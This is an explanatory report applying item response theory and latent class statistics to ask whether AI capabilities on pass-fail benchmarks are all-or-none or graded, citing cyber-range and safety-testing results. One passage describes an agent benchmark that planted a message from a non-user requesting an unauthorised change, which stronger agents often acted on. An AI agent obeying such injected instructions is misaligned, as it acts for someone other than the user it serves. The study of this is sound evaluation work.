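# Are AI capabilities all-or-none or graded? What pass-fail results can show

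## The question and the two accounts of a pass-fail score

Researchers measure what a language model can do by giving it a set of questions or tasks, called items, and grading its responses. The grader usually records only whether the model passed or failed each item. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Data*, a chapter in a textbook on measuring AI systems, describes the results as a table with a row for each model and a column for each item. In most knowledge and programming benchmarks, every cell holds a one or a zero, and a model's score is the average of its row.

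Suppose a model passes 60 of 100 items. On the all-or-none account, a capability is either present or absent, so the model can do the 60 items it passed and cannot do the other 40. Its success probability, meaning the chance that it passes a given item on a fresh attempt, is 1 for those 60 items and 0 for the rest. On the graded account, a capability varies in strength, and success becomes more likely as it grows. The model has a success probability of 0.6 on every item and happened to pass 60 this time. The average probability is the same on both accounts, but they predict different results if the evaluator runs the whole test again. The all-or-none model would pass the same 60 items, while the graded model would usually score somewhere between 50 and 70 and pass only about 36 items both times. A single run cannot show which of these would happen, and for some versions of the two accounts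 even a large table of results fits both equally well.

Mixtures are possible too. In *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents*, Lia and Dipta (2026) describe a hypothetical model that tries ten tasks four times each and passes 24 of the 40 attempts, a score of 60%. It might pass six tasks every time and four never. Or it might pass six tasks three times out of four, three tasks twice, and one never, so that it can do nine of the ten but none of them dependably. On 618 everyday tasks in simulated apps, they also measured the gap between the share of tasks that a model solved at least once in four attempts and the share that it solved every time. The gap was 9 points for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 57 for the much weaker Qwen3.5 122B. A purely all-or-none model would have no gap. The Qwen model passed 33% of its attempts, and if it had had a 33% chance on every task, its gap would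 have been about 79 points. The same calculation for Sol gives about 27. Both models therefore fall between the two accounts. Sol's smaller gap doesn't clearly make it the more all-or-none of the two, because a model that passes nearly every attempt can only have a small gap.

### What depends on the answer

One difference between the accounts concerns forecasting. If the 40 failures mark 40 missing capabilities, the next model's score depends on which of them it acquires, and the failures don't show how close any of them is to being acquired. If the failures come from insufficient strength, a modest gain in strength should raise the probability of success on many items at once, and the trend across past models is of some use in predicting the next model's score.

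The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has produced results of both appearances. Its exercise The Last Ones simulates an attack on a company network in 32 steps. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, Anthropic's Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, in 3 of 10 attempts. The runner-up, Claude Opus 4.6, had never finished but got through 16 steps on average. A later version of the same Mythos Preview finished 6 times in 10, as AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports, and also completed a second network, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts where the earlier version had not managed it at all. That looks like a strength growing by degrees. The institute's harder network, Zero Energy, gave a much sharper break. GPT-5.6 Sol failed on every attempt, then GPT-6 Astra succeeded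 in all 11 of its completed runs and GPT-6.2 Astra in all 12, by the count in Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. A jump from never to always could mean that a missing capability arrived, but a graded capability gives the same counts if it grew enough between releases. (A misconfigured router also gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended, as Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) explains, so the level of difficulty is itself a little uncertain.)

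Suppose a model fails all 10 attempts at a dangerous task in a safety test. On the all-or-none reading, the model cannot do the task. On the graded reading, it might still succeed on some attempts. A model with a 5% chance of success per attempt would fail all 10 attempts 60% of the time, and a model with a 26% chance would do so 5% of the time. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) uses a rule of thumb: if a model fails all K attempts, its true success rate could be as high as about 3/K, at 95% confidence. With 128 attempts, that upper limit is still 2.3%. An attacker who can try 200 times, with a 2% chance of success each time, has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once.

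Even this arithmetic assumes that the attempts are independent. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026), which works out what failure-free tests can certify, lists a hidden cause shared between attempts as one way its guarantee could fail. This might happen on Cooling Tower, a range that tests attacks on industrial control systems. The first Mythos Preview got stuck in the ordinary office network before reaching those systems, and AISI warned that the failure did not necessarily show weakness at attacking them. If ten attempts all stop at the same early obstacle, they provide little more evidence than one attempt would about how the model would do on the later steps.

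Published scores of zero also differ in what they cover. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examines disclosures in which OpenAI's figure covers repeated runs at one task, while Anthropic's covers many tasks with 30 attempts at each. A "0%" reported without a denominator could also be a small nonzero number rounded down.

For a user, the same question is whether more attempts would help. *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025) gives the chance of at least one success in *k* independent attempts as 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*, where *p* is the chance of success on each attempt. At *p* = 0.6, four attempts raise the chance to 97%. At *p* = 0 or *p* = 1, extra attempts make no difference. Lia and Dipta found that taking the best of four attempts instead of a single attempt raised Qwen3.5 122B's score from 33% to 65%, but GPT-5.6 Sol's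 only from 92.5% to 96%.

When work must succeed every time, repetition lowers the chance of success. A model with a 60% chance of passing a task once has less than a 2% chance of passing it eight times in a row. *Bank-World* (2026) ran 25 banking tasks eight times each. In one setting, the model Sol passed 8 tasks every time, passed 12 some of the time and failed 5 every time. Gemini passed no task every time, passed 19 some of the time and failed 6 every time. A bank could give Sol a fixed list of jobs but would have trouble writing such a list for Gemini.

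### Three levels of the question

So far "all-or-none" has referred to one model and one item, where the question is whether repeated attempts reflect a fixed state or a strength that is sometimes enough to pass. People also apply the term to a whole skill, such as long division, to mean that a model that can do one item testing the skill can do them all. They also apply it to populations of models, or to the successive checkpoints that a developer saves while training a single model, to mean that these form two groups, with and without the skill, rather than a continuum. A set of values with two separate clusters and few cases in between is bimodal, and a claim that a skill "switches on" is often a claim that models are bimodal in it.

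An answer at one level does not settle the others. In this invented example, three models each attempt five items many times.

| | Item 1 (easiest) | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 | Item 5 (hardest) | Items passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | always | always | never | never | never | 2 |
| Model B | always | always | always | never | never | 3 |
| Model C | always | always | always | always | never | 4 |

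Every cell is all-or-none, because each model either passes an item on every attempt or fails it on every attempt. But each model passes the easier items and fails the harder ones. Each also passes one more item than the next weakest model, so the models do not divide into those with the skill and those without it. Someone who saw Model B fail Item 4 a thousand times would be right that B cannot do Item 4, but wrong to conclude that the underlying skill is all-or-none.

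A skill that models either have or lack can also look graded. Suppose models with the skill pass each of the five items 90% of the time, and models without it pass each 20% of the time by luck. A model's results on a single item will then vary between attempts, which looks graded, but scores on the five items will rise and fall together across models, and the models will fall into two groups. Two groups can also result from the choice of models. An evaluator who tests five very small models and five of the largest will probably find two clusters, whatever the skill is like in the untested models.

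### Ability, items and the curve between them

Ability at long division is a latent variable, a quantity that researchers can't observe directly and instead infer from the pattern of passes and failures. In a latent trait model of a test, this variable is continuous, like height. The main family of latent trait models is item response theory, which Chen, Li and colleagues describe in *Item Response Theory* as a set of models for analysing and predicting how individuals answer test items. In a latent class model, the variable has a few separate states, often just mastery and non-mastery.

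An item response curve shows the success probability on one item plotted against ability. The simplest version is the Rasch model, which Stanford AIMS Lab's *Models* sets out for AI evaluation. For a model with ability θ and an item with difficulty β,

$$P(\text{pass}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta - \beta)}}$$

The chance of passing an item is 50% when ability equals the item's difficulty, 73% when ability is one unit higher, and 27% when it is one unit lower. Because the curve is S-shaped, the same gain in ability can be obvious on one item and barely noticeable on another. For example, a one-unit gain raises a 60% chance to 80%, but a 1% chance to only 2.7%.

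Many versions add a steepness parameter that multiplies θ − β. At a steepness of 1, the chance of success climbs from 10% to 90% over about 4.4 units of ability, and at a steepness of 10, over less than half a unit. As the steepness increases further, the curve approaches a step, with certain failure below the item's difficulty and certain success above it. Step-shaped curves therefore produce the table of "always" and "never" when ability is continuous.

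Psychologists have mostly had to assume the shape of this curve for people, because a person normally attempts each item only once. An evaluator can give an AI model the same item many times and estimate the probability of success directly, as Stanford AIMS Lab points out. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) does this with 40 attempts per model on each item.

Lucky guesses and slips complicate both kinds of model. The guess rate is the chance of passing without the capability, which is about 25% on a multiple-choice question with four options. The slip rate is the chance of failing with the capability, say by dropping a digit in a sum that the model can otherwise do. With a guess rate *g* and a slip rate *s*, an all-or-none capability gives a success probability of 1 − *s* when it is present and *g* when it is absent. In the 60% example, a model that had only 47 of the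 100 capabilities would still score about 60 on a four-option test if it guessed at the other 53 items.

Researchers rely mainly on two assumptions when they infer the latent variable from passes and failures. One is local independence, which means that once the latent variable is fixed, passing one item doesn't change the chance of passing another. If a model has a 60% chance on each of two items, it should pass both 36% of the time. Stanford AIMS Lab notes that items with the same reading passage or prompt template can break this assumption. For example, a model that misreads a passage will fail all five questions about it, and an analyst could mistake the effect of the shared passage for an all-or-none skill.

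Monotonicity is the assumption that more ability never lowers the probability of success on an item. Columbia Public Health's *Item Response Theory* lists it first among the theory's assumptions, but agents can violate it. Lia and Dipta planted in their tasks a message from someone other than the user, asking for a change that only the user could authorise. GPT-5.6 Sol passed 92.5% of attempts without the message and 32.8% with it. The much weaker Qwen3.5 35B dropped only from 39.8% to 34.7%, finishing ahead. Stronger agents came across the message more often, and their general ability at the apps partly worked against them on these items.

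### Three meanings of "threshold"

Much of the literature on all-or-none capability talks about thresholds, and the word has at least three meanings that are easy to confuse.

A detection threshold is a boundary inside the test-taker below which no information about the answer gets through. Suppose we show a model a photograph of a letter and keep shrinking it. If the model's answers have no connection to the letter below a certain size, that size marks a detection threshold. Whether people or models have such boundaries is an empirical question, and a graded account does not require them.

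The criterion is the amount of evidence a test-taker requires before answering yes. If a model checking code for bugs is told to report one only when certain, it will probably answer yes less often and miss more real bugs, though its ability to tell faulty code from sound code may not change. Because the criterion can change from one prompt to the next, a run of failures on yes-no items may reflect a strict criterion rather than a lack of information.

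The grader sets the scoring cut-off, the rule that turns an output into a pass or a fail, and has a lot of freedom in choosing it. Stanford AIMS Lab lists more than a dozen benchmarks that have both a pass-fail and a continuous score for the same items. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) compared two rules for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on one set of programming problems. One rule counted only the first solution, and the other counted a success in any of three tries. The looser rule gave more successes, as it must, but the two ranges of estimated reliability overlapped a good deal. In The Last Ones, a model passes only if it completes all 32 steps, so a model that reliably reached step 31 would have the same pass-fail record as one that never got past the first step.

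AI companies also use the word "threshold" for lines in their safety policies. One way for a model to reach OpenAI's "Critical" cybersecurity threshold is to be able to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help. Researchers set similar cutoffs on success probabilities. *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* counts a question as within a model's reach once the model's success probability passes a small value, typically between one in a thousand and one in a hundred. That definition would sort every question into one of two bins even if the underlying capability were perfectly graded.

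## What pass-fail data can and cannot settle in theory

One score from one run fits both the all-or-none and graded accounts, but evaluators usually have results from many AI models on the same items. The two accounts differ in which passes they predict will occur together, so a large enough table of results ought to distinguish them. On a short test, though, their predictions can be nearly identical, and sometimes they are exactly the same.

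### The two accounts as equations

Take a test of *K* items, and let *x*ⱼ be 1 if an AI model passes item *j* and 0 if it fails. In the two-class model, a share π of AI models has the capability. These pass item *j* unless they slip, which happens at rate *s*ⱼ, and the others pass it only at the guess rate *g*ⱼ. Under local independence, the probability of a complete pattern of passes and failures is

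$$P(x_1,\dots,x_K)=\pi\prod_{j=1}^{K}(1-s_j)^{x_j}s_j^{1-x_j}+(1-\pi)\prod_{j=1}^{K}g_j^{x_j}(1-g_j)^{1-x_j}$$

The graded rival is the normal-ogive model, a close relative of the Rasch model that uses the cumulative normal curve Φ instead of the logistic one. Each attempt at item *j* produces an unobserved score, which depends partly on ability θ and partly on chance (ε). Both have a standard normal distribution. The AI model passes if the score exceeds the item's difficulty τⱼ:

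$$y_j^*=\lambda_j\theta+\sqrt{1-\lambda_j^2}\,\varepsilon_j,\qquad P(\text{pass}\mid\theta)=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\lambda_j\theta-\tau_j}{\sqrt{1-\lambda_j^2}}\right)$$

The number λⱼ, between 0 and 1, sets how strongly the score depends on ability. The underlying scores on items *i* and *j* have correlation λᵢλⱼ. To get the probability of a whole pattern, we multiply the item probabilities at each level of ability and average over all levels.

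Haertel (1990), in *Continuous and Discrete Latent Structure Models for Item Response Data*, gave conditions under which these two models agree, showed how their item parameters are related, and illustrated the results with data from the Law School Admission Test. For full agreement, the models must give the same pass rate on each item, the same joint pass rate on each pair of items, and so on up to the complete set. For a single item, τⱼ can be set to give the right pass rate. For a pair, the two-class model implies a covariance of π(1 − π)(1 − *s*ᵢ − *g*ᵢ)(1 − *s*ⱼ − *g*ⱼ), which the normal-ogive model must match through the correlation λᵢλⱼ.

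### A worked example

Suppose half of all AI models have a skill and pass each item with probability 0.85, while the other half lack it and pass with probability 0.15. The pass rate on every item is then 50%. The chance that a randomly chosen AI model passes two given items is ½(0.85² + 0.15²) = 0.3725, well above the 0.25 expected if passing one item were unrelated to passing the other.

Now suppose instead that the skill is a continuous trait. Setting every τⱼ to zero gives the 50% pass rate. When two normal scores have correlation ρ, the chance that both are above average is ¼ + arcsin(ρ)/2π, which equals 0.3725 when ρ is 0.696. This choice was only meant to match the pairs, but it also matches the triples:

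$$\tfrac12(0.85^3+0.15^3)=0.30875,\qquad \tfrac18+\frac{3\arcsin(0.696)}{4\pi}\approx 0.30875$$

Both models also give a probability of 0.30875 to failing all three items and 0.06375 to each of the six mixed patterns. An evaluator who tested a million AI models on these three items still couldn't tell which account is right. The match doesn't depend on the example's symmetry, which only makes the numbers round. For any three items that are equally hard and equally steep, some two-class model gives exactly the same probabilities as the continuous trait.

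The two accounts come apart on a fourth item.

| Items passed out of four | Two classes | Continuous trait |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 26.1% | 26.9% |
| 1 | 19.0% | 15.9% |
| 2 | 9.8% | 14.4% |
| 3 | 19.0% | 15.9% |
| 4 | 26.1% | 26.9% |

The continuous trait puts about a fifth of AI models at a success probability between 35% and 65%, and these often pass two items and fail two. The two-class model has nobody in that range. Even so, an evaluator would need roughly 240 independent AI models to have an 80% chance of rejecting the wrong account in a standard test at the 5% level. With 50, choosing whichever account makes the results likelier would be right only about 73% of the time. (AI models that share a base model or training data are not independent, so a real collection counts for less than its size.)

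### How few classes imitate a trait

Suppose the evaluator collects the 240 results and rejects the two-class model. A defender of classes can then add a third class. If 33% of AI models pass each item with probability 0.93, 34% with probability 0.50 and 33% with probability 0.07, every pattern of results on four or five items has the same probability as under the continuous trait, apart from rounding. The two accounts differ slightly on six items, where exactly three passes should occur in about 11% of cases with three classes and about 10% with the trait. By the same standard as before, telling them apart would take more than 3,500 independent AI models.

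So few classes do so well because they have to match only one average per item. When the items are alike, the chance of passing *k* of them in a row is the average, across AI models, of the success probability raised to the power *k*. A test of *K* items therefore reveals nothing about how the success probabilities are distributed beyond these averages for *k* = 1 to *K*. A statistical model with *m* classes has 2*m* − 1 adjustable numbers, namely the success probability of each class and the shares of all but one, so two classes can match three averages and three classes can match five.

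Lindsay, Clogg and Grego proved a general version in 1991 for the Rasch model, which covers items of different difficulty. With at least (*K* + 1)/2 classes, or 21 for a 40-item test, the class version usually fits the distribution of total scores perfectly. When it does, it gives the same item difficulties as the standard method that makes no assumption about how ability is distributed.

Pass-fail data from one run of a fixed test therefore can't refute the claim that there are some unspecified number of classes. But someone who needs 21 ordered classes to defend the all-or-none account has more or less conceded that the capability is graded. The data can test the narrower claim that two classes, or perhaps three, are enough.

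### What longer tests add

Longer tests make that claim much easier to check. For this purpose, testing 20 AI models on 100 items is more informative than testing 240 on four. On 100 items like those in the example, AI models from the two classes would score around 85 or around 15, with a standard deviation below 4 points in each class. Under the continuous trait, about one in five would score between 35 and 65. If an evaluator tested 20 independent AI models and none scored in that range, the result would be evidence against the continuous trait, which would produce it only about 1% of the time.

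In *Identifiability of Latent Variable Models with Flexible Latent Distributions*, Cui and Xu (2026) proved how far this improvement goes in general. They put both kinds of model into one formula, in which an AI model with latent value *z* passes item *j* with probability *f*(βⱼ + αⱼ*z*), where *f* is a fixed S-shaped curve, βⱼ sets how easy the item is and αⱼ sets how steeply success depends on *z*. The two kinds of model differ in the distribution of *z*, which is continuous in a latent trait model and limited to a few values in a latent class model.

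One of their theorems is discouraging for any test with a finite number of items. If the distribution of *z* is smooth, then for almost any set of item parameters, an evaluator can change the parameters slightly, compensate by changing the distribution of *z*, and get exactly the same probability for every pattern. The ambiguity remains even if the two distributions must have the same mean, variance and any finite list of further moments.

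The ambiguity shrinks quickly as the test gets longer, though. For the item parameters, Cui and Xu showed that it falls faster than any power of the number of items. For the distribution of *z*, which matters more here, their upper limit on the ambiguity is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of items, so making a test four times as long halves the limit. They measure the difference between two distributions by how far, on average, you would have to move the test-takers along the scale to turn one distribution into the other. By that measure, a population at exactly two points is very close to a population in two narrow humps. A long test could therefore show that AI models form two tight clusters, but not that there are no differences within each cluster.

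Adding items also doesn't make up for having too few AI models. A benchmark with 5,000 items and 30 AI models can measure each of the 30 precisely and still provide little information about the population they came from.

The theorem holds only if the steepness of the items is limited and the number of latent dimensions is known. The number must be known because, as Cui and Xu also show, a weak extra ability can look the same as a slight change in the distribution of the main one. Most importantly, the theorem assumes that the shape of the curve *f* is known. Without that assumption, the evaluator no longer knows what a unit of ability means.

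### The ability scale can stretch

The Rasch curve is S-shaped when plotted against ability θ. Now define a new ability scale by *a* = e^θ and a new difficulty scale by *b* = e^β. The Rasch formula becomes

$$P(\text{pass})=\frac{a}{a+b}$$

On an item with *b* = 1, the chance of success is 50% at an ability of 1, 80% at an ability of 4 and 90% at an ability of 9. The curve is steepest near zero and flattens from there, so it has no S-shape and no point where the rise speeds up. Yet every AI model has the same success probability on every item as before, so no pass-fail data could favour one scale over the other.

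The same is true of any rescaling of ability that keeps AI models in the same order. An evaluator can make a gentle curve steep by compressing the ability scale around the item's difficulty, or make a steep curve gentle by expanding it. A steep item response curve is therefore not in itself evidence of a detection threshold. Two humps in a chart of estimated ability are also not enough to show that there are two kinds of AI model, because an evaluator can rescale any continuous distribution into a bell curve, even one with two humps, and the item response curves then change shape to compensate. Analysts usually choose a scale by convention, assuming a logistic curve or a normal distribution of ability, so the shapes in their results come partly from that convention and not only from the data.

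Stretching the ability scale leaves some facts unchanged. It doesn't alter the success probabilities, so whether any AI model passes an item between 20% and 80% of the time doesn't depend on the scale. Stretching also multiplies the slopes of all the curves at a given ability by the same factor, so if one item's curve is ten times as steep as another's at that ability, it stays ten times as steep. An evaluator can then reasonably ask what is special about that item.

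The vertical axis on charts of AI progress has the same problem. The research group METR reports a "time horizon", the length of task (measured by how long it takes skilled people) that an AI model completes half the time. Its estimate was 293 minutes for Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes for Opus 4.6. The step between those two releases was larger than all the progress up to Opus 4.5 if capability is proportional to minutes, but if capability is proportional to the logarithm of minutes, it was about 1.3 doublings, one more step in a long series. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI builds from many benchmarks, uses a logistic curve, so a rise from 50% to 73% on a benchmark counts as much as a rise from 73% to 88%. A different S-shaped curve would space the AI models differently.

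Minutes are real units with a real zero, but they measure task length. A mathematics student might solve in an hour a problem that would take a beginner a thousand hours of study, and few people would conclude that the student is a thousand times better at mathematics. The Rasch model provides a stronger argument for a meaningful unit of ability. If all items are equally steep, one unit of ability multiplies the odds of success by the same factor on every item. This gives the unit a fixed meaning, but only in terms of the odds of passing items like these. How those odds relate to general skill at mathematics or programming is a further question, and the relation could be curved, like the one between sprinting speed and skill at football.

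So there is probably no good vertical axis for capability in general for now. The ranking of AI models is much more reliable than the distances between them. A sudden bend in a chart may come from the choice of axis or from a change of tests partway along. For example, if newer benchmarks separate AI models more sharply than older ones, steady progress can look like an acceleration where the tests change.

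### What a second grade boundary adds

Underlying scores can be stretched without changing the results partly because only pass or fail is recorded. Suppose the scores on one item are normally distributed with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 1, and the cut-off for passing is 0. About 69% of attempts pass. If the mean were 1 and the standard deviation 2, about 69% would still pass, because every score would be twice as far from the cut-off. If the grader also awarded a distinction to scores above 1, 31% of attempts would earn it in the narrower distribution and 50% in the wider one, so the two could be told apart.

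Cole (2026), in *Binarization Flattens the Score Space*, proved this for criteria graded together. If the underlying scores follow a joint normal distribution, two sets of scores give the same pass-fail results exactly when stretching each criterion's scores around its cut-off, by a separate amount for each criterion, turns one set into the other. Adding a third grade to a criterion creates a second fixed boundary, so its scores can no longer be stretched without changing the results.

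Cole was concerned with language models that grade other models' work during training. A small Qwen model trained on mathematics and science problems while a larger Qwen model judged its answers on seven criteria. Cole then stretched the fitted scores on one criterion at a time by a factor of 1.5, making 14 cases across the two sets of problems. None of the stretches changed the pass-fail results. With three grades instead of two, a test given the original and stretched distributions could detect each stretch at least 96.5% of the time from 1,024 outputs.

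The repair is only partial, because the theorem needs the normal distribution, and the underlying statistical model fitted the mathematics and science data only roughly and failed on a set of medical questions. Without normality, the scores can still be stretched in any way that leaves the two boundaries in place. Cole also describes how no number of grades can distinguish real improvement from the effect of something else, such as a flattering style, that raises the score on each criterion in proportion to that criterion's dependence on the shared factor. In one constructed case, two AI models had identical grades even though their implied accuracy differed by 18 percentage points.

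Partial credit is worth keeping where it exists. It gives a slightly better estimate of the spread of scores on an item, but it doesn't show whether the latent variable behind those scores is all-or-none or graded.

### Simulations of the choice between models

In practice, analysts fit both kinds of model to their data and choose the one that fits better after a penalty for complexity. Lubke and Neale (2006), in *Distinguishing Between Latent Classes and Continuous Factors*, tested how often this method picks the right model by simulating data with a known structure. They had reason to worry, because a model with *k* classes implies the same correlations between measures as a model with *k* − 1 continuous traits. Telling two classes from one trait therefore requires patterns across more than two measures, as in the worked example.

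Lubke and Neale generated 100 data sets for each condition. Each simulated person had ten continuous measurements, and most conditions had about 200 people per class. They placed neighbouring classes either 1.5 or 3 standard deviations apart. They compared the fitted models using several criteria, including AIC, which has a light penalty for extra parameters, and BIC, which has a heavier penalty that grows with sample size.

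| True structure | Distance between neighbouring classes | AIC chose correctly | BIC chose correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two classes | 1.5 | 11% | 0% |
| Two classes | 3 | 12% | 97% |
| Three classes | 1.5 | 46% | 87% |
| Three classes | 3 | 40% | 71% |
| One continuous trait | no classes | 33% | 93% |

When two classes were 1.5 standard deviations apart, too close to produce two humps in a plot, comparing models by BIC never identified them, and on average a model with a single continuous trait scored better. Lubke and Neale point out that the fitted trait explained only 2% to 23% of the variation in the measurements, and argue that a careful analyst would have become suspicious and chosen the classes. They may be right, but they already knew the answer when they made that judgement.

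They also varied the sample size for a mixed structure, with two classes and continuous variation within each. At a distance of 3, AIC chose the correct structure 78% of the time with only 25 people per class and every time with 50. BIC was right 18% of the time with 25 people per class and 88% with 75. At a distance of 1.5, AIC needed 1,000 people per class to be right every time, and BIC was still right only 10% of the time. Many collections of AI models would be at the small end of this range.

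When Lubke and Neale generated data from one continuous trait and compared only class models, the three-class model scored best on the selection criteria, and nothing in the output looked wrong. In the mixed data, larger samples made this error worse because they gave the class models more detail to fit. A three-class model's good fit to a benchmark is therefore very weak evidence of real classes if the analyst hasn't also tried a continuous trait.

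These conditions were close to ideal, with continuous measurements and every assumption satisfied. In a later simulation, the same researchers cut the measurements into five-point or pass-fail answers, again with ten items but with only 30 data sets per condition. When the data contained continuous variation within classes, an analyst would still not have mistaken it for uniform classes. But the criteria did poorly at counting the classes. With 400 people, two true classes and one continuous trait within them, AIC indicated a second class in only 23% of data sets with five-point answers, and the other criteria indicated a single class. Raising the sample to 1,500 made little difference. In a direct comparison on one type of data, pass-fail answers did about as well as five-point answers, apparently because the simpler format needs fewer parameters for each extra class.

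They also warned that comparing how well models fit cannot distinguish real groups from an approximation of a continuous distribution. Two or three classes can approximate a skewed distribution, and a larger sample makes the model with classes more likely to fit best.

In *Information-theoretic latent distribution modeling*, Markon and Krueger (2006) asked how many values a latent variable needs. They reduced the number step by step and measured how much statistical information about the observed answers was lost. If going from many values to two loses almost nothing, there is little reason to keep the rest. They concluded from theory and two sets of simulations that this is a sound way to compare discrete and continuous models. Their question also suits pass-fail data, because the equivalence results make it easier to answer than whether the capability is continuous.

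The quality of the items matters as well as their number. In *Is adding more indicators to a latent class analysis beneficial or detrimental?*, Wurpts and Geiser (2014) simulated latent class analysis with 4 to 12 pass-fail items and samples of 100 to 2,000. The two response probabilities were 0.1 and 0.9 for the sharpest items and 0.3 and 0.7 for the weakest. More items and sharper items both made estimates more accurate and could sometimes make up for a small sample. This is encouraging for evaluators, who can add items to a test more easily than they can add AI models to a sample. But Wurpts and Geiser generated all their data from classes, so they didn't test whether an analyst would notice if there were none.

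### What would make a capability category-like

Even if two classes fit best on a long test with plenty of AI models, the capability may not be all-or-none in the sense people usually intend. *A Conceptual and Psychometric Framework for Distinguishing Categories and Dimensions* (De Boeck, Wilson and Acton, 2005) separates two properties that the word "category" tends to run together. These are homogeneity within each group and a difference between the groups in kind rather than amount. A structure is category-like if it has both properties and dimension-like if it has neither.

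An evaluator can check homogeneity by comparing members of the group that has the skill. If they are all alike, their remaining failures are slips, and local independence should hold within the group. If some consistently do better than others, the skill varies by degree within the group, regardless of what separates the group from the rest.

To check whether two groups differ in kind, we have to compare their results item by item. Suppose a test asks which of two decimals is larger. One group understands decimals and finds most of the items easy. The other follows the rule that the longer decimal is always larger, which gives the right answer for 0.75 and 0.5 but the wrong one for 0.25 and 0.5. This second group passes some items nearly every time and fails others nearly every time, even though the items are equally easy for the first group. A single scale of decimal ability can't explain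 this, because lower ability should make all the items harder together. If the second group had found every item harder by the same amount, the difference would have been one of degree.

By these criteria, the two classes in the worked example are only half category-like. Each class is perfectly homogeneous, but the classes differ by the same amount on every item, so they could be two points on a single scale with nobody between them. De Boeck, Wilson and Acton allow for such hybrids and treat being category-like as a matter of degree. They also distinguish both properties from abruptness. Members of a population with a wide gap in the middle can still differ only in amount, and two groups that reason in different ways can have the same average score.

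## Patterns of success across many models and items

Two AI models with the same average score can pass different items. An evaluator needs the full table of each model's result on each item to see whether they do. The table also shows how success on an item rises from the weakest model to the strongest, and whether models that pass a hard item also pass the easier ones. Researchers have looked for these patterns in tables of six to 3,811 models.

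### Curves with one, two and three parameters

Item response theory fits a curve to each item's results. The one-, two- and three-parameter logistic models give the success probability of a model with ability θ on item *j* as

$$P_1=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta-\beta_j)}},\qquad P_2=\frac{1}{1+e^{-a_j(\theta-\beta_j)}},\qquad P_3=g_j+\frac{1-g_j}{1+e^{-a_j(\theta-\beta_j)}}$$

The one-parameter version is the Rasch model, in which items differ only in difficulty βⱼ. The two-parameter version adds a slope *a*ⱼ, the steepness of the curve around that difficulty. Curves with different slopes can cross. For example, a model with ability −1 passes a steep item (slope 2, difficulty 0.5) 5% of the time and a gentle one (slope 0.5, difficulty 0) 38% of the time. A model with ability 2 passes them 95% and 73% of the time.

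The third parameter, *g*ⱼ, is the guess rate, the lower asymptote that the success probability approaches as ability falls. On a four-option question with a guess rate of 25%, a model whose ability equals the difficulty passes 62.5% of the time instead of 50%, and at a slope of 1 a model three units weaker still passes 29% of the time. Only models far below an item's difficulty provide much information about its guess rate, so a table of strong models leaves it nearly unknown.

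### Steep slopes and the Guttman pattern

As the slope grows without limit, the two-parameter curve becomes a step:

$$\lim_{a_j\to\infty}P_2=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if }\theta>\beta_j\\ 0 & \text{if }\theta<\beta_j\end{cases}$$

If every item has such a step, each model passes all the items below its ability and fails all the items above it. This is called the Guttman pattern, and the invented table of Models A, B and C near the start of the report is an example. Five items of different difficulty allow 32 rows of passes and failures, and only six of them fit the pattern.

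The ability behind a Guttman pattern is still graded. If models simply had or lacked the skill, the steps would also have to occur at the same difficulty, so that each model passed all the items or none. Adding guesses and slips to that pattern gives the two-class model.

Real tables contain reversals, in which a model passes the harder of two items and fails the easier one. Suppose two items have the same slope *a* and models can't pass by guessing. Among models that pass exactly one of the two, the odds that it is the easier one are *e* to the power *a*(β₂ − β₁), where β₁ and β₂ are the difficulties of the easier and harder items. These odds don't depend on the models' abilities. If the difficulties are one unit apart, the item passed is the easier one in 73% of these cases at a slope of 1, and in all but about one in 22,000 at a slope of 10.

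Frequent reversals therefore suggest gentle slopes, but they can have other causes. A model that guesses on two four-option questions because it can't answer either will get only the harder one right 19% of the time, however steep the curves are. Reversals also occur when two items depend on different skills.

### The drop in success on four benchmarks

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ZipBench*, found something like the Guttman pattern in language models. They wanted to shrink benchmarks to a small subset of items, and in part of their theory they assume that a single ability governs success. To check this, they ran 20 models repeatedly on each of four multiple-choice benchmarks: MMLU and MMLU-Pro, which cover academic subjects, and Winogrande and HellaSwag, which test common sense. They estimated each item's difficulty and plotted each model's success rate against it. In every plot,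 success was high on the easy items, fell near a particular difficulty, and stayed low on the hard items. The fall came at a higher difficulty for stronger models.

Item difficulty was calculated from the same kind of pass-fail data that the plots show. Items that most models failed were ranked as hard, so success rates were bound to fall somewhat as difficulty increased. But each of the 20 models has little influence on the ranking, and the plots suggest that mostly the same items are hard for different models.

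They are much weaker evidence of steep item response curves, because any curve with a positive slope produces a drop. The trend lines are also moving averages over neighbouring items, so a value of 50% near the drop is as ambiguous as any other average score.

Huang and colleagues also saw no pairs of models that had equal scores but solved different halves of a benchmark. This is evidence against a sharp division into two skills, but a milder division would only make the drop more gradual, which would be hard to notice in a plot.

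### How quickly success rises from weak models to strong ones

In *Are Benchmarks Reliable?*, Hu, Liang and colleagues (2026) instead followed each item across models. Their method, BSDProbe, gives every item 20 times to each of six models, ordered from weakest to strongest by accuracy on the benchmark. They applied it separately to the Qwen3 family, the older Qwen2.5 family, and a mixture of models from several families. The largest model had 32 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

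For each item, they fitted the closest sequence of success rates that never falls from one model to the next. They placed the six models at equal steps from 0 to 1 and defined two measures:

$$\text{position}=Q_{0.50},\qquad \text{width}=Q_{0.75}-Q_{0.25}$$

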